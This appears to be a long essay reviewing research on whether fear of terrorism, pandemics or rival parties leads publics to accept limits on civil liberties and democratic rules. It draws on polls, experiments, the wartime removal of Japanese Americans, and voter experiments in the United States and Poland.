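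Rally effects are much stronger in studies of the United States and of September 11 than in other studies. The average correlation was 0.155 in American studies, 0.053 in most other countries and almost zero in Israel. Studies of September 11 found an average of 0.224, and all the others 0.061. Researchers who used the European Social Survey to examine eight deadly jihadist attacks found no consistent rise in trust in parliament, politicians, the police or the courts. Trust in most of these institutions rose after one of the 2015 attacks in Paris, but trust in the police and the courts fell in Russia after the 2011 bombing of a Moscow airport.

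The research also has large gaps. Only seven of the 326 studies come from outside the West and Israel, and only 2% of the results concern far-right terrorism. Almost two-thirds of the studies used students or other convenience samples.

Western publics seem to react to Islamist terrorism about as strongly as they did in the years after 2001, although many commentators believe they have grown used to it. Researchers tested this by updating Godefroidt's data to 2023 and keeping only the studies of Islamist terrorism in Western democracies, which left 837 results. Effects appeared to shrink a little each year after 2001, but 63% of the studies before 2005 took place in the United States, where effects are larger, compared with 22% of later ones. Once the researchers adjusted for this and for differences in method and in the number of deaths, the decline was close to zero.

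They also compared two attacks near London Bridge, in June 2017 and November 2019. Both happened during election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using the same website to find out which party they agreed with. Visitors in the three days after each attack supported tough security policies more than visitors in the three days before. In 2017 the shift would have moved someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 57th percentile, and in 2019 to about the 55th, even though the second attack killed far fewer people and Britain had suffered two others in between. People may well get used to attacks where they happen every week, but Western countries have had too few to test this.

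### What the pandemic added

A pandemic is a cleaner test of fear than terrorism because it frightens nearly everyone at once and gives them no enemy to be angry with. For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues gathered about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. At the start, 77% of respondents on average were willing to sacrifice their own rights during a crisis like the pandemic. The share ranged from 42% in Japan to 83% in China.

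These levels are hard to interpret. The statement respondents judged gave a purpose, the "health and well-being of the whole society", but no specific right or time limit, so it was easy to agree with. Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to disagree. The changes within countries are more informative, and Alsan and colleagues tested in two ways whether fear caused them.

In one analysis, Alsan and colleagues used local death rates to estimate how fear affects people's willingness to give up rights. When Covid deaths rose in a region, people there became more worried, whatever their politics. The researchers compared each region with itself from week to week, adjusting for changes that affected every region, the strictness of government policy and earlier deaths, and used only the part of people's fear that rose and fell with local deaths. They estimated that a rise in fear of one standard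 deviation, roughly the difference between an average person and someone more worried than 84% of the population, made people 10.5 percentage points more willing to sacrifice their own rights. The increase was 12.9 points for relaxing privacy protections, 17.4 points for letting the government control the media, and 22.9 points for suspending democratic procedures and giving the country's leader more power, which would be the hardest change to undo.

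The other method was an experiment in six countries, in which Alsan and colleagues showed a randomly chosen half of respondents an explanation of how quickly an epidemic grows, how it can overwhelm hospitals and how measures such as social distancing can slow it. By this method, one standard deviation more fear made people 16 points more willing to sacrifice their own rights, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 31 points. This time the effect on willingness to suspend democratic procedures was 13.8 points, smaller than the effects on privacy and press freedom, so it remains unclear which rights fear endangers most.

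Alsan and colleagues also asked how many lives a measure would have to save before people would accept it. On average, respondents who had not seen the information would accept phone tracking of infected people only if it prevented at least 49 of every 100 deaths. A one-standard-deviation increase in fear lowered that threshold by about 11 deaths. It also made people 22 percentage points more likely to want a link to a contact-tracing app, from a base of 47%. Asking for a link is a small step, but it is closer to behavior than agreeing with a statement. Fear had no clear effect on support for restrictions on movement.

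All these figures describe a large increase in fear, which neither local deaths nor the information usually produced. The information raised fear by only 0.13 of a standard deviation, so reading it made people about 2 points more willing to sacrifice their rights. A one-standard-deviation rise in local deaths raised willingness by less than 1 point. The explanation of social distancing may also have persuaded people that restrictions work, giving them a reason to accept restrictions even if they were no more afraid. If so, the experiment overstates the effect of fear because it partly measures the kind of reasonable choice that Hobbes would have approved.

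### Why a little more fear can change many minds

Small average effects are hard to square with the sudden changes that sometimes occur, such as the rapid fall in French opposition to phone tracking in the spring of 2020. A simple model that Alsan and colleagues use to interpret their results helps explain how both can happen. Each person *i* perceives some level of danger, *R<sub>i</sub>*, and has a threshold for each right *j*, *c<sub>ij</sub>*. She is willing to give up the right when the danger she perceives is above her threshold:

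*R<sub>i</sub>* > *c<sub>ij</sub>*

Imagine two towns of ten people each, where everyone rates the danger of an epidemic at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers below are the lowest danger ratings at which each person would accept phone tracking.

| | Thresholds | Willing at 50 | Willing at 56 | Willing at 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 20, 35, 48, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 75, 90 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
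| Town B | 10, 25, 40, 55, 65, 72, 80, 86, 93, 99 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When the danger stood at 50, a poll would find 30% support for phone tracking in both towns. Then a few more people fall ill and everyone's estimate of the danger rises to 56. Five people in Town A change their minds, raising support there to 80%, but only one person in Town B does. A further rise to 62 changes nobody's mind in either town. A small increase in fear moves many people only when many thresholds lie just above the current level of danger. An ordinary poll can't show whether they do, so equal support doesn't mean that two towns are equally attached to their privacy.

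Governments can gain support by raising *R*, for instance by exaggerating the danger, or by lowering *c*, for instance by promising to delete the data. Experience of oppression can raise *c*. Alsan and colleagues found that South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or had a close relative who did, were substantially less willing than others to sacrifice their rights. Germans born in the former East Germany became less willing to do so than West Germans as the pandemic went on. Shklar would have expected this, although memories of oppression disappear when the generation that has them dies.

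In the model, if only *R* has risen, support for phone tracking in Town A falls back to 30% once people feel as safe as before. But if people have meanwhile got used to tracking and their thresholds have dropped, some of the added support will remain. Alsan and colleagues did not try to separate these two effects, though they found that willingness to sacrifice rights fell from March to mid-June 2020, as cases and worry declined.

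### How long the effect lasts

Most studies of terrorism cannot show how long its effects on opinion last, because only 7% of those in Godefroidt's collection followed opinion over time. The average correlation between terrorism and hostility to outgroups was 0.143 when researchers measured reactions immediately and 0.062 when at least a day had passed.

Researchers used monthly British Election Study surveys from 2004 to 2014 to track opinion for four months after three deadly attacks: the London bombings of July 2005, the Glasgow airport attack in 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013. Before the attacks, about 52% of respondents thought the risk of terrorism was getting worse. In the first few days afterward, more than 75% did, and four months later the figure was still, on average, above its earlier level.

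Most of that persistence came from the 2005 bombings, which killed 52 people. Fear stayed high for the whole four months afterwards. After the Glasgow and Rigby attacks, it rose about as sharply in the first week but was back to normal, or close to it, after a month. Three foiled plots against aircraft raised people's sense of danger by about 40% less than the deadly attacks did in the first week, and the effect soon disappeared.

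Fear can last longer than the changes in opinion it causes. British people still felt at greater risk months after the 2005 London bombings, but other research found that their views on counterterrorism policy had changed for only a few weeks. People may stay worried and still conclude that new police powers would not help.

In the United States, opinion took longer to recover. Gallup asked whether the government should take all steps necessary to prevent terrorism, even if it meant violating "your basic civil liberties". *One Year Later, Concern for Civil Liberty Rising* (Carlson, 2002) reports that 47% agreed in January 2002, 40% in June and 33% in September. In 2011, 25% agreed and 71% put civil liberties first. In June 2015, when the rise of the Islamic State had renewed concern about terrorism, 30% agreed, according to Gallup's *Americans Still Say Liberties Should Trump Anti-Terrorism*.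 Most of the change came within a year of the September 11 attacks, and later threats reversed little of it.

A few weeks after September 11, 55% of people polled by Pew Research Center said the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. That share was 40% in January 2007 and 27% in 2009, but it was back at 40% in 2011, according to Pew's *Balancing Act*. The decline was less steady than in Gallup's polls. Support for giving up liberties had also been highest immediately after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 and lower in the next two years.

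Opinions about particular measures can be more stable. Heimlich found that between 2007 and 2009, the general belief in sacrifice fell sharply, but views on two specific restrictions hardly changed. About a third of Americans approved of searching possible terrorist sympathizers without a warrant, and half approved of denying them free speech.

On the whole, these results count against the idea that a single frightening event permanently weakens the public's attachment to its rights. But a leader who acts quickly needs public support for only a short time, because laws can stay in force after opinion changes. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of September 11, near the height of the public's willingness to give up rights, and most of its provisions remained law after opinion had changed.

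### How the question changes the answer

In 2011 three American polling organizations asked about liberty and terrorism, and a politician could have used their results to defend almost any position.

| Pollster | What respondents had to accept | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Himberger and colleagues, for AP-NORC | It is sometimes necessary to sacrifice some rights and freedoms to fight terrorism | 64% |
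| Pew Research Center | The average person will have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism | 40% |
| Pew Research Center | The government should monitor personal phone calls and e-mails to curb terrorism | 29% |
| Gallup | The government should take all necessary steps, even if they violate basic civil liberties | 25% |

The AP-NORC question, from a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, is the easiest to agree with. Someone who thinks a judge should be able to order a wiretap on a bomb-maker can agree that sacrifices are "sometimes" necessary. Gallup's wording allows the government to do anything it considers necessary and calls the result a violation. People who choose the same side in both polls may have quite different policies in mind.

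The wording of a survey question also affects whether fear appears to matter. Himberger and colleagues found that Americans who worried about becoming victims of terrorism were no more likely than others to say that sacrificing rights is sometimes necessary. But when they had to choose the government's top priority, 48% of the worried chose security, compared with 22% of those who did not worry much. The worried were also more likely to support detaining foreign suspects for long periods without charge (59% vs. 45%) and monitoring internet searches (54% vs. 45%).

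Changes over time are safer to compare than levels, as long as the question stays the same. The share of Americans who told AP-NORC that it is sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights for security fell from 64% in 2011, ten years after September 11, to 54% in 2021 (*Civil liberties and security*, 2021) and 48% in 2023 (PBS). Republicans account for much of the fall. Their agreement dropped from 69% in 2011 to 46% in 2021, while Democrats' views hardly changed. By 2023 Democrats had also become less willing, but 55% of them still agreed, compared with 44% of Republicans (AP-NORC, 2023). Part of the reason for the overall decline may be that Americans trusted their government less.

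Pollsters also get different answers when they specify whose rights are at stake. In 2011 only 29% of Americans wanted the government to monitor "personal telephone calls and emails". But in Pew polls between 2006 and 2009, between 48% and 54% approved of monitoring the communications of "Americans suspected of having terrorist ties" without a court's permission.

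## Whose rights are given up

Americans in the Pew polls were more willing to let the government monitor suspected terrorists than to let it monitor their own calls and e-mails. This fits the second step of the pessimistic argument, in which people accept losses that fall on others, because few respondents would have thought of themselves as suspects. The comparison is rough, because Pew Research Center asked the two questions in different years, and the question about people's own calls and e-mails also included a reason for the monitoring.

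The answers to another pair of questions show no sign of selfishness. In April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing, 53% of Americans with an opinion thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, and 57% said they were willing to give up some of their own. Davis collected these figures for *Negative Liberty*, his book on the survey he ran with Silver. People may be more willing to sacrifice others' rights when those others belong to a recognizable group.

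Simple arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose that detaining one resident in a thousand would make everyone slightly safer. A purely selfish person supports the policy when the safety she gains, *b*, is worth more to her than the harm she expects:

*b* > *p* × *c*

Here *c* is the harm of being detained and *p* is her chance of being detained. In 1940 people of Japanese descent made up about one in a thousand residents of the mainland United States. If the government chose that share of residents by lottery, *p* would be 0.001 for everybody, and nobody would agree unless the extra safety was worth more than a thousandth of the harm of detention. If the government detains an ethnic group of the same size, *p* is 1 for its members and 0 for the other 99.9%, who will accept the policy for even a tiny or imaginary gain in safety. Most people care at least a little about harm to others, so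 a policy like this wins a majority only if they care too little to outweigh the safety they expect to gain.

### The removal of Japanese Americans

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. Within days the FBI arrested more than a thousand Japanese immigrants, including community leaders, Buddhist priests and language teachers. At first few people demanded anything broader, and several West Coast newspapers urged readers to trust their Japanese American neighbors. The mood changed in January, after more Japanese victories in the Pacific and an official report that spies in Hawaii had helped the attackers. Politicians, columnists and farm groups began calling for mass removal. A spokesman for California vegetable growers later admitted to the *Saturday Evening Post* that the growers wanted Japanese farmers gone for selfish reasons.

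Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, recommended removing Japanese Americans in mid-February. He argued that the absence of sabotage so far was a sign that sabotage was coming, so no evidence could have counted in their favor. Attorney General Francis Biddle and FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover thought mass removal unnecessary, but President Roosevelt sided with the War Department. On February 19, 1942, he signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude "any or all persons" from areas they chose. The order did not mention the Japanese. The United States was also at war with Germany and Italy, and German submarines were sinking ships off the Atlantic coast, but the army never removed German or Italian Americans as a group.

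In March Congress made it a crime to disobey the military's orders, and no member voted against the law. The army then cleared the coast district by district, often giving families about a week to sell or store what they owned. It held most of the families at racetracks and fairgrounds before moving them to ten guarded camps inland.

The poll in which 93% approved of moving non-citizens and 59% approved of moving citizens was taken in March and April, when the removal was already under way. According to YouGov, 25% opposed moving citizens, while only 1% opposed moving non-citizens. The Office of Facts and Figures' *Preliminary Results of Nation-wide Survey of Public Opinion on Japanese Evacuation* (1942), a summary by a wartime information agency, reports that 64% wanted the people who were moved kept under strict guard as prisoners of war, and only a third would have paid them the same wages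 as other workers.

In December 1942 Gallup asked whether the Japanese who had been moved from the coast should be allowed to return after the war. Gallup's archive now records 35% in favor and 48% against. *Many Westerners Oppose Return of the Japanese* (1942), Gallup's column in the Seattle Times, shows less hostility: 35% would let everyone return, 26% would let only citizens return, 17% would let nobody return, and 22% were undecided. The figures do not match exactly, but the 48% probably includes many people who would have let citizens return.

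Westerners were more hostile than the rest of the country. In the five western states that Gallup surveyed, 31% would let nobody return, 58% would not shop at Japanese-owned stores, and 97% thought the army had done the right thing. Westerners lived closer to the supposed danger, but also in places where white farmers and workers had campaigned against Japanese immigrants for decades.

Fred Korematsu, a 23-year-old welder born in Oakland, refused to leave. Police arrested him in May 1942, and a court convicted him of remaining in a forbidden area. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3 in *Korematsu v. United States*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that judges must examine any restriction on a single racial group with great suspicion, but accepted the army's claim that it had no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. He ruled only on the order to leave the coast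 and avoided the question of detention. Justice Frank Murphy pointed out in dissent that Britain had given individual hearings to about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in roughly six months. Justice Robert Jackson, who also dissented, compared the ruling to a loaded weapon that any later official could pick up by claiming an urgent need.

On the same day, in *Ex parte Endo*, the Court ruled unanimously that the government could not detain a citizen it admitted was loyal. The War Department had announced the end of the mass exclusion one day earlier, and the last camp closed in March 1946. President Ford formally ended Roosevelt's order in 1976. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction because government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the army's claims. Five years later, after many detainees had died, Congress apologized and awarded $20,000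 to each survivor. The Supreme Court did not repudiate *Korematsu* until 2018, in a decision that upheld restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries.

When YouGov asked Americans about the removal again in 2025, only 26% thought it had been right to move and detain non-citizens, and 17% thought so about citizens. Questions about Arabs and Arab Americans are a harder test, because it is easy to condemn a policy aimed at people nobody now fears. In a *Newsweek* poll soon after September 11, 62% said it would be a mistake for the government to put them under special surveillance, while 30% supported it. That was considerable restraint so soon after an attack, although the question's comparison to the treatment of Japanese Americans may have encouraged it. In 2025 only 40% thought such surveillance would have been a mistake, 34% supported it and the rest were unsure. A person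 can consistently reject detention and accept surveillance, which is much milder, but many Americans who condemn what happened in 1942 have evidently not drawn a general rule from it.

### How far officials led opinion

Officials arguably shaped this opinion as well as following it. Soon after Pearl Harbor, interviewers from the Agriculture Department spoke to people in San Francisco, Seattle, Los Angeles and California's Imperial Valley. According to the political scientist Amy Fried, people wanted everyone of Japanese descent watched until the authorities knew who was disloyal, but tended to think that most were loyal. Opinions were more negative in rural areas and among people who worked or competed with Japanese Americans.

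Senior officials discussed these findings as they considered removal. Agriculture Secretary Claude Wickard stressed the attitude of state officials and the tension in farming districts as the planting season approached, so he seems to have focused most on the places where hostility was greatest. After the government decided on removal, researchers tested messages about it on the public. Officials also withheld some findings from the public. When the agency that ran the camps sent the spring survey to the War Department, the agency's information director asked the department to keep it confidential because "we do not want it public at this time".

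The 93% therefore approved of something that the president and the army had already declared necessary. Some of them must have assumed that the army knew something they did not. No comparable national poll was taken before the order, so nobody can say how much of the approval came from the announcement itself. But this reply helps the optimist only a little, because the second step of the argument requires only that the public go along with an injustice, not that it demand one.

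### Tolerating people one dislikes

A poll about one hated group in wartime can't show whether people generally respect the rights of those they dislike. Political scientists have argued for nearly fifty years about how to measure that kind of tolerance.

The older method uses a fixed list of groups. The General Social Survey (GSS), which has interviewed American adults regularly since 1972, asks whether a communist, for example, should be allowed to make a speech in the respondent's community, teach in a college and keep his book in the public library. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer devised these questions for a survey in 1954. Smith (2009), in *A Review of the Stouffer Civil Liberties Items*, gives the results for 2008:

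| Person described | Would let him speak | Would let him teach | Would keep his book |
|---|---|---|---|
| A homosexual | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| An opponent of all religion | 76% | 60% | 71% |
| A communist | 66% | 59% | 68% |
| An advocate of military rule | 65% | 51% | 69% |
| A believer in Black inferiority | 58% | 52% | 64% |
| A Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States | 41% | 29% | 50% |

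The figures show that most Americans would let a communist or an atheist speak, but not a speaker they associated with the latest threat. The low figures do not show how Americans regard ordinary Muslims, because the last description is harsher than most of the others.

In *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (1979), John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus argued that people can only tolerate something they object to. A man who has nothing against atheists is not being tolerant when he lets one speak. They therefore doubted that the large rise in measured tolerance of communists, atheists and homosexuals since the first surveys meant that people had become more tolerant. In their least-liked-group method, respondents first choose the group they like least from a list that includes groups on the left and the right. The interviewer then asks whether members of that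 group should be allowed to teach in public schools or hold rallies, and whether the government should tap their phones.

By this measure, many Americans in the 1970s had stopped worrying about communists and now disliked another group more. Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus concluded in their 1982 book, *Political Tolerance and American Democracy*, that the targets of intolerance had changed since the 1950s but its extent probably had not. They took some comfort from the variety of targets. If 80 people in a town of 100 would silence the group they like least, but they are evenly divided among eight groups, each group has only ten opponents. If all 80 choose the same group, most of the town would silence it. A war or a terrorist attack can unite people against one group in this way.

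The political scientist James Gibson questioned even that reassuring conclusion. In *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* (1986), he found that people who supported repressing left-wing groups also supported repressing right-wing ones, so they might join a campaign against almost anyone. Other critics objected to the lists of groups in the surveys. One early study included the Black Panthers and the Symbionese Liberation Army, which had recently engaged in violence, so respondents who refused them a platform may have been objecting to the violence rather than the groups' opinions.

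*Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era* (Mutz 2024) used the least-liked-group method with a national panel between 2020 and 2022, letting respondents choose from nine groups on the left and nine on the right. More than half of those who answered all four surveys changed their choice at least once, but the questions still measured their tolerance about as reliably as the GSS does. This suggests that people have a general level of tolerance that does not depend entirely on which group they have in mind. In October 2022, 72% of respondents chose a right-wing group. Half of all respondents, and 30% of Republicans, chose a racist group.

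Tolerance of racist speech has also fallen in the GSS, while tolerance of other kinds of speech has risen over the long term. In *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* (2022), Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Morris Levy found that each generation born after the baby boom was less tolerant of racist speech than the one before. They attribute this to a growing belief that such speech harms minorities and undermines equality. That belief has little to do with fear of an enemy, so threat is only one of the things that make people restrict others' rights.

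Sniderman (2023), in *Political Realism*, makes a similar point about Western Europe. In several countries large majorities of non-Muslims, often 75% or more, would deny Muslims democratic rights in particular situations, for instance by not letting them rent a meeting room in a public library. Sniderman thinks only a minority simply hate Muslims. In his account, the majority forms when the meeting is about conservative religious teaching on women, because liberals then see their own values as under attack.

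The fixed-list method and the least-liked-group method measure different things. Gay teachers who kept their jobs because their neighbors had stopped objecting to them benefited, whether or not the neighbors had become more principled. But that doesn't protect the next group that people learn to fear. Gibson also warned, in *Measuring Political Tolerance and General Support for Pro–Civil Liberties Policies* (2013), against equating general support for civil liberties with tolerance. He regards support for civil liberties as a policy preference about which democrats can reasonably disagree, whereas intolerance denies political freedoms to particular groups. A poll that asks about "security" may not distinguish someone who wants stricter airport searches for everyone from someone who wants them only for Muslims.

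### Who refuses the trade

Willingness to give up rights also differs greatly between groups. Davis used eight questions from the survey that followed September 11 to measure how often respondents chose civil liberties over security. Black Americans chose civil liberties 67% of the time on average, whites 58% and Latinos 54%. The gap between Black and white respondents remained after he controlled for factors including education, ideology and trust in government.

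White and Latino respondents who worried more about another attack trusted the federal government more, but Black respondents who worried more trusted it less. Davis regards this distrust as a healthy and useful part of Black Americans' response to politics. They had good reason for it, since the FBI had wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr. and tried to disrupt the civil rights movement in the name of national security. Belonging to a minority does not by itself make people defend civil liberties, as the Latino scores show. Black respondents were themselves more likely than whites to define a "true American" narrowly, by such things as birthplace and religion, and those who felt most threatened were the most likely to do so.

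Many white Americans also opposed singling out a minority. Overall, 82% of respondents opposed racial profiling, which Silver told Michigan State University was much higher than he and Davis had expected. Yet most respondents wanted to make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organization. They apparently saw a moral difference between suspecting people for their race and suspecting them for their associations, although officials can easily use one as a substitute for the other.

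The pandemic surveys found a similar pattern in many more places. In every country they studied, Alsan and colleagues found that people disadvantaged by income, education or race were less willing to sacrifice rights than their more advantaged neighbors. Experience of communist rule seemed to have a similar effect in South Korea and Germany. One possible reason is that people who have been mistreated by officials expect abuse. Poorer people may also have had more to lose, since waiters, unlike lawyers, could not work from home during a lockdown.

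The effect of education depends on whose rights are at stake. People with less schooling were less willing to give up their own rights during the pandemic, but in the 2008 GSS they were also less willing to extend rights to all six of the unpopular speakers. The surveys covered different countries and dangers, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is evidence against ranking people on a single scale of support for liberty.

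### Fortitude and fairness

Pessimists say that people lack the fortitude to keep their freedom when doing so is dangerous. The polls of 1942 are poor evidence for this, because most respondents were giving up nothing of their own. They showed too little concern for their neighbors, which was unfair but may have had little to do with a lack of fortitude. Korematsu, who risked prison to stay where he was, had the fortitude that the pessimists say is missing. This doesn't prove the optimists right, because a country can lose its liberties one minority at a time while most citizens remain determined to defend their own.

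If people accept a policy because the burden falls on others, calming them will not do much good. Jackson, who dissented in *Korematsu*, suggested a better safeguard in a 1949 case about advertising on trucks. He wrote that nothing protects people from arbitrary government better than making officials impose on everyone the rules they would impose on a minority, because officials who can choose a few victims escape the anger of the majority.

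Britain came close to testing this after the House of Lords ruled against detaining only foreign suspects. Parliament could have extended detention to British citizens, but instead replaced it with control orders, which could apply to citizens and foreigners alike and typically imposed curfews, electronic tags and limits on whom a suspect could meet. In November 2005, four months after the London bombings, the House of Commons also rejected a proposal to let the police hold any terrorism suspect for 90 days without charge, though it doubled the existing limit from 14 days to 28. Members of Parliament had other reasons for replacing detention and rejecting the 90-day limit, including distrust of Tony Blair's government after the invasion of Iraq.

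## Whether voters punish their own side for breaking democratic rules

People can also feel threatened by the politics of their fellow citizens. Those who believe a rival party would ruin the economy or persecute people like them may accept a leader who breaks democratic rules to keep that party out of power. In March 1966, three months before the army seized power in Argentina, Gallup asked Argentines whether it would be good or bad to ban followers of former president Juan Perón from future elections. Educated people usually express the strongest support for democracy, but the most educated Argentines were the least opposed to the ban. Svolik (2019), in *Polarization versus Democracy*, argues that they put their economic interests ahead of democracy because Perón's movement wanted to redistribute income.

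Elected leaders now do more damage to democracy than armies do, as Bermeo argued, and Svolik attributes about four in five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s to elected leaders. Many of these leaders stayed popular in countries where most people said they believed in democracy. Throughout the 2000s, while Hugo Chávez was weakening Venezuela's institutions, between 70% and 90% of Venezuelans agreed that democracy was the best system of government. In 2016 Svolik asked Venezuelans to choose between a left-wing candidate who would keep the electoral commission biased toward the government and a right-wing candidate who would make it independent. A narrow majority chose the right-wing candidate, but most people on the left preferred the left-wing one.

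### Why voters who value democracy may not defend it

Graham and Svolik use a simple model to explain how this can happen. In the version with a single issue, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is

*u* = −*α*(*x* − *y*)² − *δM*

Here *x* is the policy the voter wants, *y* is the policy the candidate offers, and *α* is how much the issue matters to her. *M* is 1 if the candidate breaks democratic rules and 0 otherwise, and *δ* is how much she minds the rule-breaking. She votes for whichever candidate gives her the higher *u*.

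Suppose the issue is taxes, on a scale from 0 to 10, and voters are spread evenly along it. Let *α* be 1 and *δ* be 4. Candidate A stands at 6 and breaks the rules, while candidate B stands at 4 and keeps them. If both had kept the rules, everyone above 5 would have voted for A. But a voter at 5.5 now gets −0.25 − 4 = −4.25 from A and −2.25 from B, so she votes for B. Everyone else between 5 and 6 also switches to B, and A loses the votes of 10% of the electorate.

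If A had stood at 8 and B at 2, only the voters between 5 and 5.33 would have switched, about 3% of the electorate. Voters care equally about democracy in both elections, but in the second, most of A's supporters could punish him only by accepting a tax policy very far from the one they want.

The model has no separate term for fear, but a voter who fears the other party will behave like one who sees the candidates as far apart or cares intensely about the issue. The formula also implies that if a voter expects both candidates to break the rules equally, the penalties cancel out and *δ* no longer affects her vote. A leader can therefore protect himself by persuading his supporters that the other side cheats too.

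### What Americans chose

Graham and Svolik tested the model in the late summer of 2018 by giving 1,691 Americans their candidate-choice experiment. Each respondent made 16 choices between two candidates for a state legislature, whose profiles listed their party, their positions on one economic and one social issue, and personal details such as age and profession. In seven of the choices, one candidate also supported something undemocratic, such as closing polling stations in areas that favored the other party, prosecuting journalists, or having the governor ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

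The penalties were small even though the vast majority of respondents had correctly rated these practices as undemocratic in an earlier round of the survey. Candidates lost the most support for prosecuting journalists, about 16 percentage points, and the least for banning protests, about 10. Respondents punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs or for underpaying their taxes.

The finding that only about 13% of voters would desert their own party comes from contests between a Democrat and a Republican. When neither candidate broke the rules, 63.05% of respondents chose the one from their own party. When their own party's candidate broke them, that share fell to 54.76%. The drop of 8.29 percentage points is about 13% of those who would otherwise have supported the candidate, or about 8% of all partisans. Voters were much harsher toward the other party. Among those who would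 otherwise have crossed party lines to support a candidate, 34% abandoned him if he broke the rules.

Fear of the other party is probably only part of the reason for this leniency. In a contest between two Democrats or two Republicans, voters can reject a rule-breaker without helping the other side. The penalty in these contests was 13.3 points, compared with 10.4 when the candidates came from different parties. If fear were the main reason, the difference should have been far larger. Respondents were also more lenient toward rule-breakers from their own party than toward those from the other. Some may have trusted their own politicians' motives.

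### When a few points are enough

The average penalty of 11.7 points includes many unrealistic contests, such as those in which a Republican wanted higher taxes than his Democratic opponent. The lower figure of 3.5 points comes only from contests in which a Democrat faced a Republican who was further to the right on both issues.

Whether losing 3.5 points can remove a rule-breaker from office depends on how close the election would have been and on whether his former supporters switch to his opponent or stay at home. Each vote he loses shrinks his lead by two if it goes to his opponent, but by only one if the voter stays at home. The table shows the effect for every 100 people who would have voted.

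| Result if he had kept the rules | 3.5 switch to his opponent | 3.5 stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | Loses, 47.5 to 52.5 | Loses, 47.5 to 49 |
| 52 to 48 | Loses, 48.5 to 51.5 | Wins, 48.5 to 48 |
| 55 to 45 | Wins, 51.5 to 48.5 | Wins, 51.5 to 45 |

A candidate who would otherwise have won by more than about seven points still wins even if everyone who leaves him votes for his opponent. Most members of Congress are in that position. Only 5.1% of U.S. House districts had a margin below 6.9 points in 2016, and 15.2% did in 2018. Presidential candidates are more vulnerable, since the national vote margin was under five points in every election from 2012 to 2024. But some violations help a candidate more than the lost votes hurt him. If closing polling stations keeps 4% of voters away, all of them the opponent's supporters, the rule-breaker more than makes up for 3.5% of voters staying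 home in protest.

A real candidate faced a penalty of about this size in Montana's 2017 special election. Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate, assaulted a journalist when nearly all the absentee ballots were already in, and the state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements. Graham and Svolik compared absentee and election-day ballots from 87 precincts in five counties and estimated that he lost 3.6 points among election-day voters.

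Gianforte still won, by 50.2% to 44.1%. About 73% of the ballots were absentee, which limited the damage, but he would probably have won even if absentee voters had known about the assault. If they had reacted as election-day voters did, he would have lost about another 2.6 points of the two-party vote and won by about 50.6% to 49.4%. This assumes that the five counties were typical of Montana. It is also unclear how many voters saw the assault as an attack on press freedom and how many simply thought that a congressman shouldn't hit people. Montanans elected Gianforte governor in 2020.

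Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from experiments like Graham and Svolik's. He thinks the important number is the share of partisans who stay with a rule-breaker from their own party when the alternative is a democratic candidate from another party. He found that enough partisans defect in long-standing democracies to make democratic decline highly unlikely. He was more worried about newer democracies with very popular leaders. In an experiment in the Philippines just before the 2022 presidential election, 67% of the governing bloc's supporters stayed loyal to an undemocratic candidate.

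If the other third all voted for a single opponent, a leader supported only by his own bloc would need that bloc to make up about three-quarters of the electorate. But Philippine presidential elections have no runoff, so a leader could win with a much smaller bloc if the defectors split their votes among several opponents.

Scoggins's optimism about older democracies is harder to accept, because these experiments probably exaggerate how readily partisans defect. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, 37% of respondents chose the other party's candidate when nobody had broken any rules, largely because the researchers had assigned the candidates' policies at random. In recent American presidential elections, usually fewer than 10% of partisans have voted for the other party.

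### Two tests in Poland

Voters in these experiments judged candidates who had not yet taken office, but people usually elect a leader first and find out later that he breaks the rules. Jacob's *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* reproduced this sequence in a survey in Poland. Participants chose between candidates from the governing Law and Justice party and the liberal Civic Coalition in a hypothetical runoff. Some then learned that their candidate had won and had refused to appoint members of another party to the electoral commission. They generally disapproved, but hardly any changed their vote in the next election. Well-informed and liberal-minded participants were more critical, but they too mostly stayed with the candidate.

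Polish voters near the border with Belarus had a more personal reason to punish their government. In 2021 Belarus began helping migrants cross into Poland, and that September the Polish government declared a state of emergency in a strip extending an average of about three kilometers from the border. The government restricted residents' freedom of movement and assembly and kept journalists and aid organizations out. Residents had to pass armed checkpoints and submit to car searches. The emergency lasted three months, and some restrictions continued for another seven.

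Charasz and Menon (2026), in *Will People Surrender Civil Liberties in Exchange for Action Against Migration?*, compared voters inside the strip with voters just outside it. Both groups lived close to the crisis, but the restrictions on civil liberties applied only inside the strip. If the restrictions had made people angry at the government, Law and Justice should have lost more support inside the strip than outside it between the 2019 and 2023 elections. They found no sign of this, and no shift toward parties that had criticized the emergency or toward those that wanted an even harder line.

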